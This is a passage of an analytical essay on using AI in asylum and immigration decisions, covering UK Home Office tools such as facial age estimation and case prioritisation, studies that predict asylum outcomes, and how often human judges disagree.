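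The timing of human review also matters. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered a planned agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada for automated security checks. As Chatham House explains, the Court wanted a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against the passenger. The same rule for asylum would require a person to review the evidence before a refusal but not before a grant, which fits the argument that only refusals need someone to take personal responsibility.

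### Whether preparing the file is already judging

Critics doubt that software can prepare a file without making judgements about the claim. An opinion article in Undark (2026), an American science magazine, argues that even tools limited to summarising interviews and finding policy information become part of how officials read a claim before deciding it. A summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit requires a judgement about what matters less.

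This judgement can be a legal one. The woman who talked about officials closing her brother's market stall never mentioned that her family belonged to a minority. Software that treats her claim as one about a threat from a local policeman may leave the stall out of the summary as background, but the stall may be the most important thing she said if the claim is about ethnic persecution. To write a good summary, the software would first have to identify the reason for the persecution, which is part of the examiner's job.

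A list of the points in dispute carries a similar risk. A judge who starts from Copilot's list may examine each point carefully without asking whether any are missing. If both sides have lawyers at the hearing, the lawyers can raise a missing point, but a claimant without a lawyer may not know that it is missing.

Ranking cases involves other judgements. A ministry that deals with strong claims first shortens the wait for people who are likely to be refugees, but lengthens it for those whose claims are harder to understand, such as survivors of torture who cannot yet talk about it. Chatham House warns that sorting cases can itself do harm, even if a person makes every final decision. It cites a Dutch court which ruled that a system for choosing which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud violated privacy, even though the system made no final decisions.

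Canada and Australia have explored a gentler form of sorting in their visa systems, in which software could make only neutral or favourable decisions, so it could not refuse anyone. This can still disadvantage applicants the software does not favour, if an official treats the absence of a quick approval as a warning. Hiding the software's result from the official would prevent this, unless she guessed it from having received the case.

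Defenders can reply that officials have always relied on other people's selections. Interpreters choose words, researchers choose which reports to put in a country file, and clerks summarise evidence for judges. Nobody concludes that the clerk decides the case. On this view, what matters is whether the decision-maker can discover and correct a poor selection.

The comparison is fair, but the software would need to be open to the same checks as a clerk. A judge can ask her clerk why he left out the market stall, and she may know from experience that he overlooks such things. Clerks also differ in what they overlook, whereas a ministry that uses one model for every claim may lose the same kind of detail from thousands of files.

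A second reply is that the official reads the whole file anyway and uses the summary only to find her way around it. This meets the objection if she does read everything, but then the summary saves much less time. If she skips the transcript, she relies on the software to select her evidence. A government therefore cannot claim the full time saving if it says its officials read the whole file.

Some uses avoid most of this conflict. Transcription leaves the selection to the official, and she can check doubtful words against the recording. A search tool that shows her the original reports can widen what she reads, especially if she also searches for evidence that supports the claimant. Software could also check a draft refusal after she has read the file, as the judges' version of Copilot may do, and prompt her to explain why she did not mention the market stall. She would then spend longer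 on the case, and the ministry would have to justify the tool by the wrongful refusals it prevented.

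## The view that AI strengthens exclusion whoever decides

Critics of border technology argue that giving an official the final decision does not change what a ministry wants its software to do. In their view, if ministers want more removals, even a conscientious official with a well-tested tool will help to carry them out. These critics think that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than who builds the system, for what purpose, and how little power the people it affects have to refuse it.

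Molnar and Gill (2018) made this case about Canada in *Bots at the Gate*. The Canadian government had experimented with automation in immigration since at least 2014, and in 2018 it asked companies about an "Artificial Intelligence Solution" that might cover requests to stay on compassionate grounds and the risk assessments officials make before removing someone. People fleeing violence often turn to these procedures as a last resort.

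Molnar and Gill urge officials to ask what a system is meant to optimise. A company that wants to save money on recruitment may define a good employee as one who stays for years, and its software will then favour applicants who seem likely to stay. An immigration ministry could likewise define success as fewer wrongful refusals, faster decisions or more removals, and its system could rank the same claimants differently under each definition.

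The critics argue that governments test technology on displaced people, that these people cannot freely consent, that governments seek efficiency more in refusing and removing people than in protecting them, and that secrecy prevents anyone from challenging the results.

### Testing on people who cannot refuse

Molnar and Gill call immigration law a "high-risk laboratory" because non-citizens often have weaker legal protection than citizens and less money to defend their rights. In Canada, a claimant may have no right to an interview or to see all the evidence. When Molnar and Gill wrote, the courts generally asked only whether an immigration decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. A faulty tool could therefore do serious harm before a judge examined it.

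The history of facial age estimation only partly fits this claim. Companies developed the software to keep children away from alcohol, cigarettes and adult websites, so shoppers and internet users encountered it before refugees did. But a mistake does far more harm to a refugee. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, calls the British plan "a world-first" that other European countries are likely to copy.

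The Home Office compares its plan with websites and supermarket checkouts that scan a customer's face. A shopper who declines the scan can show an identity card instead, but the girl who landed in Britain without papers has none. She may also fear that refusing will look like an admission that she is lying, so even a signed consent form would be little evidence that she agreed freely.

However, states do not normally ask for consent when they decide claims, and nobody freely chooses a suspicious interviewer. If a lack of consent ruled out AI, it would also rule out much of the existing procedure. The objection is stronger against experiments, just as a doctor may give an unconscious patient a proven treatment but needs a much better justification for enrolling him in a trial of an unproven one.

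A ministry can avoid most of this problem by running the software on photographs and hiding the results from the officers who decide. If an officer sees an unproven estimate, the child she is assessing bears the risk of the experiment. Human Rights Watch, the technology rights group Foxglove and 61 other organisations have asked the government to stop, arguing that it is experimenting on children and that pilots lead to wider use.

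### What the speed is for

In January 2026, Open Rights Group argued that using language models to reduce the asylum backlog reinforces high refusal rates and removals in practice. It gave no figures showing that the tools had caused any refusals. A tool that shortens reading time could speed up grants just as much.

Ministers' aims for particular systems are better documented. LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* quotes Alex Norris, the border security minister, as saying that age estimation would ensure that people who "game the system" are "identified, detained and removed without delay". He also promised support for those who deserve it. In November 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown* described plans for live facial recognition at transport hubs, which could find people who have overstayed a visa. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had doubled the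 enforcement budget and wanted tens of thousands more raids, arrests and deportations. A camera that searches for people on an enforcement list has little to do with protecting refugees, but the purpose of an interview summary depends on the policy under which it is used.

### The visa-streaming tool

In 2020 the Home Office scrapped a tool that gave risk scores to visa applicants from certain countries. It did so after a legal challenge over the use of nationality, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*.

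A risk score of this kind can help produce the evidence that seems to support it. Suppose officials normally refuse 15% of applicants from a country, but refuse 30% when a high score leads them to look harder for problems. If the ministry then uses refusal rates to update its scores, the extra refusals will look like proof that applicants from that country are risky. The software has made it harder for these applicants to get in, even though a person decided every case.

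Officials can also exclude a nationality without software. In March 2026 Mahmood temporarily halted new study visas for students from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan, according to *UK*, a news summary from the European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE). The halt affected whole nationalities more bluntly than a risk score would, but it was easier to oppose than a hidden score, which opponents would first have to discover. Mahmood announced the halt publicly, along with several asylum reforms, and about 100 of her own party's MPs wrote to her with their concerns.

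### The case-prioritisation tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system, or IPIC, recommends people for particular immigration decisions or for enforcement. According to The Justice Gap's *Migrants’ rights campaigners call for end to use of ‘robo-caseworker’ AI tool*, the information it uses includes ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained details through a freedom of information request, fears that officials will rubber-stamp the recommendations because accepting one takes less effort than examining it critically.

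Any office with a backlog has to deal with some cases first. Being early in the queue helps a sick man if officials are about to consider his request to stay, but harms him if they are choosing whom to remove. To judge IPIC, an outsider would need to know how many people it recommends for each purpose, how often officials disagree with it, and whether either figure varies by nationality. The published descriptions don't include this information, so no one can conclude from them that the system is used mainly to remove people.

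IPIC therefore offers more support for the critics' claim about secrecy than for their claim about purpose. A man who does not know that software selected him cannot tell a judge that it used someone else's old conviction. Open Rights Group makes secrecy a central complaint in its October 2026 report, *Automated Discrimination*. In the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, the group calls opacity "a foundational issue" and criticises the Home Office for citing national security to limit its answers to information requests.

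A ministry may have good reason to hide the exact signs it uses to detect fraud, since people could learn to avoid them. That reason does not apply to staff training, but the Home Office has also refused to disclose how it trains staff on its asylum tools. Secrecy makes the critics' case harder to prove, because they cannot measure bias without seeing a system's results.

### Facial age estimation

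Age estimation is the best documented of the three systems. In July 2025 ministers told the UK Parliament that it could be fully integrated into age assessments during 2026. That date has since moved to 2027. The Home Office has chosen software from Cognitec, a Dresden company, and has asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the tests.

The Home Office refused to release an internal evaluation, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy dated April 2025. The ministry had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly photographs from visas and residence permits. On average, the best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, its average error was 4.6 years. It is unclear from the report whether this supplier was Cognitec. In 2025,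 officials questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

The average error therefore runs from around 2.5 years, for the best systems near the age of 18, to 4.6 years for these girls. Even an average error of two years is large near the age of 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on a person's true age, software with that average error would estimate that about one in five people aged exactly 16 were 18 or older, along with about a third of those aged exactly 17 and almost half of those a week short of 18. With an average error of 4.6 years, it would classify about one in four girls aged exactly 14 as adults.

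The actual software also tends to overestimate age, at least on photographs of the quality taken at the American border. According to Lighthouse Reports, Cognitec's software classified two-thirds of 16-year-olds in those photographs as adults. It could not have classified most of them as adults if its estimates were as likely to be too low as too high. Even with better photographs, it classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults.

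The Home Office has not said how wide its safety margin would be, and a wider margin does not protect every group equally. With a cut-off of 18, which leaves no margin, 16-year-olds from West Africa were more than twice as likely as those from Eastern Europe to be classified as adults. With a cut-off of 24, they were more than ten times as likely. A higher cut-off can still reduce mistakes in both groups. If, for example, mistakes fell from 50 to 11 in every hundred West African children and from 20 to 1 in every hundred Eastern European children, both groups would be safer, but West Africans would make up a larger share of the children still misclassified.

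Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that every algorithm in the American tests shows demographic differences, and that its own bias is low compared with others of similar accuracy. This may be a reason to choose Cognitec, but it doesn't show that any of these algorithms is good enough to use on children.

### Comparing the software with officers

From July to December 2025, officers working without the software judged 1,885 people to be adults, and 326 of them (17%) later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Another 377 people were still waiting for a decision. For the whole of 2025, the Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, counted 755 children whom officials had wrongly treated as adults.

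This 17% cannot be compared directly with the software's two-thirds because the officers' figure is the share of people judged to be adults who were really children, whereas the software's is the share of 16-year-olds it classified as adults. Suppose officers assess 100 children and 300 adults, and judge 50 of the children and 250 of the adults to be adults. Children make up 17% of the 300 people judged to be adults, even though the officers were wrong about half the children. In a fair test, officers and the software would assess the same people, and investigators would later establish those people's ages by other means.

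The Home Office wants officers to use the software as a check on their own judgement. A second opinion helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If officers and software each misjudge 20 in every 100 children and their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only about four. If both misjudge the same exhausted and malnourished children, they will agree on all 20 wrong answers. In IBTimes UK's *Home Office Slammed By Hundreds of Charities for Using AI*, Kamena Dorling of the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium says existing evidence shows that AI and people make similar patterns of errors. If so, the software would make officers more confident without making them much more accurate.

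Petra Molnar returned to this subject in July 2026, when she compared facial age checks to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, in The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026). Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* calls the comparison dubious. It fails as an argument about accuracy, because a face does reveal something about a person's age, whereas a skull reveals nothing about character. It works better as a warning that officers may find it easier to defend a doubtful decision if a machine has produced a number that supports it.

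### Delay, audits and harm without AI

Rejecting new tools can leave people waiting in a system that already harms them. Context reported that 90,686 asylum cases in Britain were awaiting an initial decision at the end of 2024, and that most applicants waited at least six months. Molnar and Gill acknowledge similar problems in Canada, including long waits, separated families and indefinite detention, and stress that their scepticism is not an endorsement of existing practice.

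So far, Britain's asylum tools have not produced an obvious gain in speed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' calculation that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain these figures, so they do not prove that the software slowed decisions. But ministers who defend the tools as a way to cut delays need evidence that they save time overall.

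Statistical methods can also help refugees. Lighthouse Reports used them to show that age estimation works worse for West Africans, and a similar analysis of asylum decisions could find officials who refuse one nationality unusually often. A lawyer could use the results to argue for reopening cases. But usually only the government has the necessary records, so the benefit depends on whether it shares them or acts on the findings.

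The halt to study visas and the many children whom officers misjudged in 2025 show that governments can exclude people without AI. But software may make a harmful policy cheaper to apply. A ministry that needs hundreds of officers to find people for removal has to pay them, and some may object or leave. If software finds the same people in an afternoon, money and staff limit the policy less.

### Objecting to the tool or to the policy

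Critics of these systems ask for different things. Molnar and Gill called for a freeze on new systems until existing ones met a binding government standard, and for public rules about where officials may experiment. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warned, as EIN reported, that age estimation could create new risks for children "unless accompanied by robust safeguards". According to UA.News, Open Rights Group wants a public register of government AI and a ban on tools such as ChatGPT in asylum applications. It has also asked the Home Office to suspend its two asylum tools and commission an independent evaluation. An evaluation is useful only if good results could count in the tools' favour, yet the group also argues that fairness requires a fundamental change in policy.

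A trial could separate the two kinds of objection by keeping the policy the same and changing only the tool. Officers at some ports would see the age estimates while officers at others would not, and social workers who did not know the estimates would later assess everyone. If the tool led officers to treat more children as adults, critics would have a strong case against it. If officers made this mistake just as often without the tool, banning it would not protect those children, and critics would do better to oppose the practice of judging age by appearance. The trial would be an experiment on children, so the Home Office would first need good results from tests in which officers could not see the estimates.

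Ministers could also keep the tool but let officers use its estimates only to treat a supposed adult as a child, never the reverse. More adults would be placed in children's accommodation, but fewer children would be detained with adults, unless officers became careless because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. People who object only to the government's purpose could accept this rule, but those who think it wrong to scan a child who cannot refuse would still object. Whether ministers adopted the rule would also be evidence of their motives, because it would protect children without helping to catch adults who claim to be under 18.

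For visa streaming, researchers could compare refusal rates before and after the Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020. If the gap between high-scoring nationalities and others narrowed, the scores had probably contributed to it, but if the gap remained, officials or the visa rules were probably producing it without the tool. The comparison is difficult because the pandemic changed who applied for visas at almost exactly the same time.

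## Whether asylum has correct answers that a machine could learn

Researchers can test age-estimation software because every claimant has an actual age, which investigators can sometimes establish later. It is much harder to establish whether someone was a refugee. A machine-learning system usually learns from past cases labelled with the right answer. An asylum office may have hundreds of thousands of cases, but each label records what an official decided, and nothing in the file shows whether the claimant would have been persecuted.

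UNHCR holds that recognition only declares a refugee status the person already has. If so, every case has a correct answer, but nobody has a reliable list of those answers for training or testing a system.

### Copying past decisions

A system trained on past decisions copies officials' mistakes, and testing it on other old cases will not reveal them. If officials have often disbelieved women who went home briefly before fleeing, the system will learn to refuse such women, and its developers will count those refusals as correct because they match past decisions.

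The same claim may also get a different label in a different year. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) examines 59,112 published Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. The grant rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. Part of that difference may come from changes in who applied or in which decisions the authorities published. But if some people refused in 2000 would have succeeded in 2012 on the same facts, a system trained on both years learns from contradictory examples.

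A model that learns from judges' decisions can be more accurate than the judges themselves. Suppose three judges each decide 70% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the three would be right about 78% of the time. A model that reproduces the usual decision on a type of claim can improve on individual judges in the same way, because one judge's careless mistakes hardly affect a pattern drawn from thousands of cases. The gain disappears when judges share a mistake. If all three believe that a frightened woman would never go home for a photograph, they will misjudge a woman who did, and so will a model trained on their decisions.

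*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) describes two ways to assess an official. A "gold standard" tests her on model cases with known expected responses, while a "community standard" compares her with her colleagues. A community standard cannot detect a fault they all share, and it is the only standard that past asylum decisions can supply. Model cases could supply a gold standard, but they may not resemble the claims officials actually see, and someone would have to decide the right answers.

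Researchers may also depend on the asylum office to explain its own records. Kinchin describes how Arvidsson and Noll tried and failed to build a system that would identify bias in refugee decisions. To select and organise their data, they had to rely on explanations from the migration agency that had made the decisions.

### What happened after the decision

A bank can train a lending model on records of who repaid. The asylum equivalent would be a record of who suffered persecution after returning home. No such record can exist for recognised refugees, because the state does not send them back. States could record what happens to the people they refuse and remove, but they seldom do.

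Tracing removed people would fill only part of the gap. If researchers traced 1,000 of them and found that 30 were in prison for their politics, that 3% would be the rate among people whom officials had considered safe to return. A model trained only on them would probably underestimate the danger to new claimants, some of whom face much greater risks.

Random assignment of cases to judges could help researchers narrow the gap. If a strict judge and a lenient one hear similar claims, the strict judge will refuse some people the lenient one would have recognised as refugees. Tracing those people after their return would show how much danger they faced. But researchers would learn this only because the state had returned people who may have been refugees.

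Even complete records would not show whether each refusal was correct, because someone who faced a real risk of persecution may return home unharmed. Researchers would have to estimate a claimant's risk from what happened to many similar people. If 10 out of 100 similar returnees were persecuted, the true risk could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, using the usual 95% margin of error. Narrowing that margin to 2.5 percentage points either way would take about 550 similar returnees, and there may never be that many for an unusual claim.

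### When conditions or the law change

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, retrained their model of American asylum hearings once a year, using every case up to 31 December to predict outcomes over the next twelve months. If a war broke out in March, decisions on the resulting claims could not affect the model's predictions until the following January, and then only if judges had made them by the end of December.

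One possible example is that Chen and Eagel's model performed badly in the early 2000s on people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in one court, probably in New York. They tentatively connect this with the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and ended in July 2003. They attribute about 40% of the model's errors to this one group, but that cannot be right for the whole period. It would mean more than 43,000 wrong predictions about Congolese claimants, and in a larger set of American records, only Chinese claimants have that many cases. The figure may refer only to errors from the early 2000s.

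An official who reads about a coup can take it into account the same day. A language model with access to current reports could too, an advantage over a model that works only from past outcomes. But the official and the language model would still have to judge how the coup affects a particular claimant before there are any decisions made since the coup to learn from.

Legal change causes a similar problem. In *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (2022), Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues found an unusually high rate of successful appeals in Denmark in 2013, and they think the most likely reason is a new interpretation of the law. They also cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which a model predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, but only 58% when the researchers delayed updating it.

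### How well models predict decisions

Several research teams have tried to predict asylum decisions. Their accuracy figures mean little unless the reader also knows how often judges refuse claims. If judges refuse 75% of claims, a program that always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time without using any information about the cases.

The best-known American study is *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017). It used 602,500 records, in which judges granted asylum in 35% of cases. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on four-fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. Given only the judge's identity, the model was right 71% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting refusal. Adding the applicant's nationality raised accuracy to 76%. Using all the information available when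 the case opened, including the applicant's language, the hearing location and whether the applicant had a lawyer, raised it to 82%. The abstract gives 80% for judge and nationality alone, and other researchers have repeated that figure, but the paper's detailed results do not support it.

Chen and Eagel used 137 inputs, including the weather and the news, to predict asylum decisions in 492,903 American hearings from 1981 to 2013. Their model reached 82% accuracy by 2013. One important input was each judge's average grant rate, which included decisions made after the one being predicted. Without inputs of this kind, average accuracy was 79%, only about four points better than always predicting refusal. The original model predicted refusal for 30,009 of the 124,474 people to whom judges had granted asylum, or nearly one in four.

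Katsikouli and colleagues extracted 13 features, including religion, nationality and type of claim, from about 8,000 summaries of Danish appeals from 2003 to 2020. They tried every combination of these features with six learning methods. A single decision tree was right in 83 to 92% of cases. But most appeals fail, so the researchers also built a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy on that sample fell to between 44 and 78%. Another method scored about 78% on the full set whichever features it used, so they concluded that its predictions were mostly guesses. *Danish Asylum Adjudication using Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing* addresses the same imbalance using more than 15,515 decisions from 1995 to 2021, but describes its results as preliminary.

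Barale and colleagues tried to predict the outcomes of Canadian asylum cases from what a judge would know before the hearing, such as the claimant's age, origin and documents. Their model was right 73.9% of the time, one percentage point more than if it had predicted refusal in every case. Another model, given the full text of each decision, scored 94.9%. That text includes the judge's reasons, so the second model was classifying finished decisions rather than predicting them.

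| Study | Information used | Accuracy | Always predicting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, US | Judge only | 71% | 65% |
| Dunn and colleagues, US | Everything known when the case opens | 82% | 65% |
| Chen and Eagel, US | Case, judge, court, news and weather, without later decisions | 79% | 75% |
| Katsikouli and colleagues, Denmark | Up to 13 features, decision tree, balanced sample | 44–78% | 50% |
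| Barale and colleagues, Canada | Known before the hearing | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Barale and colleagues, Canada | Full text of the decision | 94.9% | 72.9% |

These models lack much of the information that decides a claim. Kinchin cites Piccolo's observation that a true forecast cannot include every legally relevant factor, because judges establish some, such as credibility, only while deciding the case. Kinchin adds that none of the studies she reviewed explicitly based its inputs on the legal criteria for refugee status. If a ministry used such a model to guide decisions, simple categories like religion and family size would start to stand in for those criteria.

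The Danish results qualify one of her worries. A model that recorded only whether an account contained discrepancies could penalise the Iranian woman for an interpreter's arithmetic mistake. Katsikouli and colleagues found discrepancies in nearly 40% of the appeals, and applicants without them succeeded only very slightly more often. But all these applicants had already been refused once, so discrepancies may have mattered more at the first decision.

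### Consistent law or prejudgement

High predictability can be a sign of good decisions, but bad decisions can be just as predictable. If a militia is killing everyone it finds from one minority, judges should grant every claim from that minority, and a model that knows only the claimant's ethnicity will predict these decisions perfectly. The model will predict the decisions of a judge who refuses everyone without listening equally well.

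Dunn and colleagues found that American judges whose decisions were easy to predict held fewer hearing sessions on average before deciding, which suggests that some may have made up their minds early. They acknowledge that part of the pattern is automatic, because a judge who nearly always refuses asylum is easy to predict whatever her reasons. They doubt that easier cases explain the rest, since courts assign cases to judges at random. Auerbach and Sobel object that different judges hear different types of case. When they analysed applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they found substantial potential agreement between judges.

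Barale and colleagues argue that asylum decisions can be fair even if a model can predict them from legally irrelevant details. A hearing date has no legal weight, but it can indicate whether a war had started. Nationality and religion can directly affect how much danger a person faces.

Researchers can learn more by checking whether decisions respond to evidence that should matter. In the Danish appeals, applicants who reported torture won about twice as often when a medical examination supported their account. If the board had prejudged every case, that difference would not appear. There were few torture cases, though, and the comparison does not show whether the board gave the medical evidence enough weight.

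An accurate prediction of a judge's decision is useful even if the decision is poor. Dunn and colleagues suggest that legal clinics could use their model to estimate an applicant's chances before taking a case. That estimate should account for any prejudice the judge may have, because the lawyer needs to know what the judge will probably do. Deciding claims, however, requires working out what the judge ought to do.

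### Language models as deciders and as readers

Language models can apply a written definition to a new account without using a ministry's old decisions, which avoids directly copying one country's officials. But developers still need correct answers to test whether the model applies the definition well.

An early experiment shows how easily agreement with people can take the place of a correct answer. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play American immigration officers and choose between pairs of invented immigrants, 10,000 times. They then compared the results with people's choices in an earlier study. Both models and people preferred applicants with more education and a job waiting. Mao and Zhao treat this as evidence that such models could help with immigration decisions, though they also found bias over nationality. GPT-4 almost always rejected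 applicants who had previously entered without permission, while people were only 28.7% less likely to choose them. These models are now old, and the task was about whom a country would like to admit, whereas refugees do not have to be more useful than other applicants to qualify for asylum.

In two studies from 2026, newer models read decisions that people had already made. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee cases, two language models disagreed about the outcome only once in 555 decisions. Outcomes are relatively easy to find in a written decision. It was harder to establish whether the claimant had applied late, and the result was "unclear" in 172 cases. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that either is accurate.

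In *ImmigrationReason*, Afsharrad (2026) used Claude models to extract information from 12,375 American appeals over employment visas, once from the original documents and once from transcriptions. The two versions agreed about 97% of the time on the type of visa and the outcome, but differed on at least one of five main fields in 27.5% of cases. After a stronger model had resolved the differences, experts reviewed 500 records and judged all of them correct. This is good evidence that current models can read immigration decisions, but not that they can make them. Afsharrad also warns that recent decisions state the outcome in the opening paragraph, so researchers who test prediction must remove it first.

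### Machine lie detection

In a laboratory, developers of lie-detection software can avoid the label problem by asking volunteers to lie or tell the truth, so they know which answers were false. But a volunteer who lies on request has little to lose, whereas a truthful claimant may be describing a rape to an official who could send her home. Signs of stress that distinguish liars from truthful people in the laboratory may not do so in her interview.

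The EU's iBorderCtrl project tried lie detection on travellers at the border. Even a detector that worked much better than chance would wrongly accuse many refugees. Suppose 1,000 people claim asylum, 700 of them truthfully, and a detector correctly classifies 75% of the truthful people and 75% of the liars. It would flag 225 of the 300 liars and 175 of the 700 truthful claimants, so about 44% of the people it flagged would be telling the truth.

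The result also depends on how many claimants lie, which nobody knows. If 900 of the 1,000 were truthful, the same detector would flag 300 people, and 225 of them would be telling the truth. A ministry could not tell from the number of flags what share of them were wrong.

If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, an official should grant any claim that has more than a 10% chance of being valid. Assuming for simplicity that every truthful claimant is a refugee and no liar is, a claimant the detector flags has a 44% chance of being a refugee. That is above the threshold, so the detector's output should not change any decision. With 700 truthful claimants in every 1,000, the detector would have to classify more than 95% of both truthful claimants and liars correctly before a flag justified refusal.

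The detector would be less useful in real cases, because refugees sometimes lie. A man may give a false account of his route because a smuggler told him to, and still face torture at home. The software might correctly detect that lie, but detecting it would not settle his claim.

### Parts of the task that do have answers

Deciding a claim also involves many smaller tasks, and some of these have answers that anyone can check. For example, a reader can check whether a country report says that police released the militiamen, and can see that the two records of the Iranian woman's interviews give different years for her arrest. Developers can therefore measure how well software finds such things, for instance by placing ten known passages in a long file and counting how many a search tool returns.

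Such a test shows only whether the software found the contradiction. A tool that finds every contradiction may do no better than chance at explaining them. A ministry that reported a single accuracy figure for both tasks would make the tool's explanations look more reliable than they are.

Law has a similar mixture. Linna and Linna note that retrieval tools can find the relevant regulations, but that AI systems may struggle with terms that call for discretion, such as a person's "habitual residence". The term matters in refugee law because a stateless person's claim depends on the country where she used to live. Software can check which version of a statute was in force on a given date, but if a stateless woman has spent her life moving between two countries, someone still has to decide which was her habitual residence. Linna and Linna propose breaking legal work into specific requirements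 that developers can test, and starting with simple cases.

Appeals can supply another kind of label. Afsharrad's collection contains about 9,000 passages in which the reviewing body criticised the original decision, for instance because an officer had ignored evidence or demanded something the law did not require. With a similar collection from asylum appeals, developers could train software to warn an official when her draft refusal does not mention a medical report. These labels are still human judgements, but they concern narrower questions, and a reader can often check them against the file. They would come only from refusals that someone had appealed, so mistakes against people without lawyers might be missing from the training data.

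## How well people decide asylum claims

An AI system would protect refugees better than officials do if it made fewer serious mistakes, so a comparison has to start with how many mistakes officials make now. Nobody can count these directly, because there is no reliable record of the correct decisions. Researchers have instead studied how much judges disagree about similar claims, and governments have had other staff re-examine some decisions.

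### Disagreement between judges

In the early 2000s, a Colombian who sought asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) examined American asylum decisions made between 2000 and 2004, from the first interview to the federal appeal courts. It compared officials who had heard many claimants from the same country, in the same place and period. Clerks had assigned many of the claims at random.

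Those two rates imply many mistakes if the judges heard similar claims and every claim has a correct answer. Suppose each judge hears 100 Colombians, of whom 50 are refugees. The first judge grants five claims, so at least 45 refugees are refused. The second grants 88, so at least 38 people who are not refugees are recognised. Together they make at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. If only 20 in each 100 were refugees, the first judge would make at least 15 mistakes and the second at least 68, which is still 83 in total. The rates alone do not show which judge is right more often.

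Some of the variation is related to the judges' backgrounds. Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, report that female judges in the original study granted asylum 44% more often than male judges. Judges who had practised immigration law privately, worked for a non-profit organisation or taught law also granted it more often. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found similar differences between judges after allowing for the court and the type of case.

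Sean Rehaag, a Canadian law professor, found the same pattern in his own country in *Troubling Patterns in Canadian Refugee Adjudication* (2008). In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations* (2012), he studied the Federal Court judges who decide whether a refused claimant may challenge the refusal. One judge had allowed about 1% of these requests and another 78%. A second layer of human review may therefore add another element of chance, because the outcome also depends on which judge is assigned.

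Asylum grant rates still differ widely between judges in the same city. TRAC, an American research project that collects immigration court records, reported in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that individual judges' rates over about six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures combine nationalities, and some judges mainly hear the cases of people in detention, so differences in the cases may explain part of each gap.

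A single judge can also be inconsistent. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the one before. The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. A judge who has just granted two claims may expect the third to be weak, although the order of the cases has no bearing on its strength. The effect is much smaller than the gap between the two judges in Miami, but no legal argument could justify it.

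Raman and colleagues conclude that outcomes in American immigration courts depend mostly on politics and the judge, not on the merits of the claim. They analysed nearly six million proceedings, treating cases as similar if they shared a nationality, a court and a five-year period. They measured how often a judge's decisions matched those of other judges in similar cases, and how often similar cases ended differently under another political climate, defined by the president's party and how the state voted. They report explaining 58.54% of the variation in decisions, using both measures according to the abstract but politics alone according to the introduction.

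Their data can't support that conclusion, because the records contain nothing about the merits of each claim. Two Hondurans in the same court may have quite different claims. If half the people in a group were refugees and every judge decided correctly, a judge's decisions would match only about half of her colleagues' decisions, whereas they would all match if every judge refused everyone.

### Agreement on refusal

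American judges refused 94.1% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), whereas they had granted more than half of claims earlier, during Joe Biden's presidency. Part of the change came from replacing the judges. Over the 2025 and 2026 financial years, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of the judges in post before then. The judges fired in New York on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum in 85.5% of cases on average, according to TRAC (2025).

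The judges who stayed also became stricter. Of 130 who decided claims throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points.

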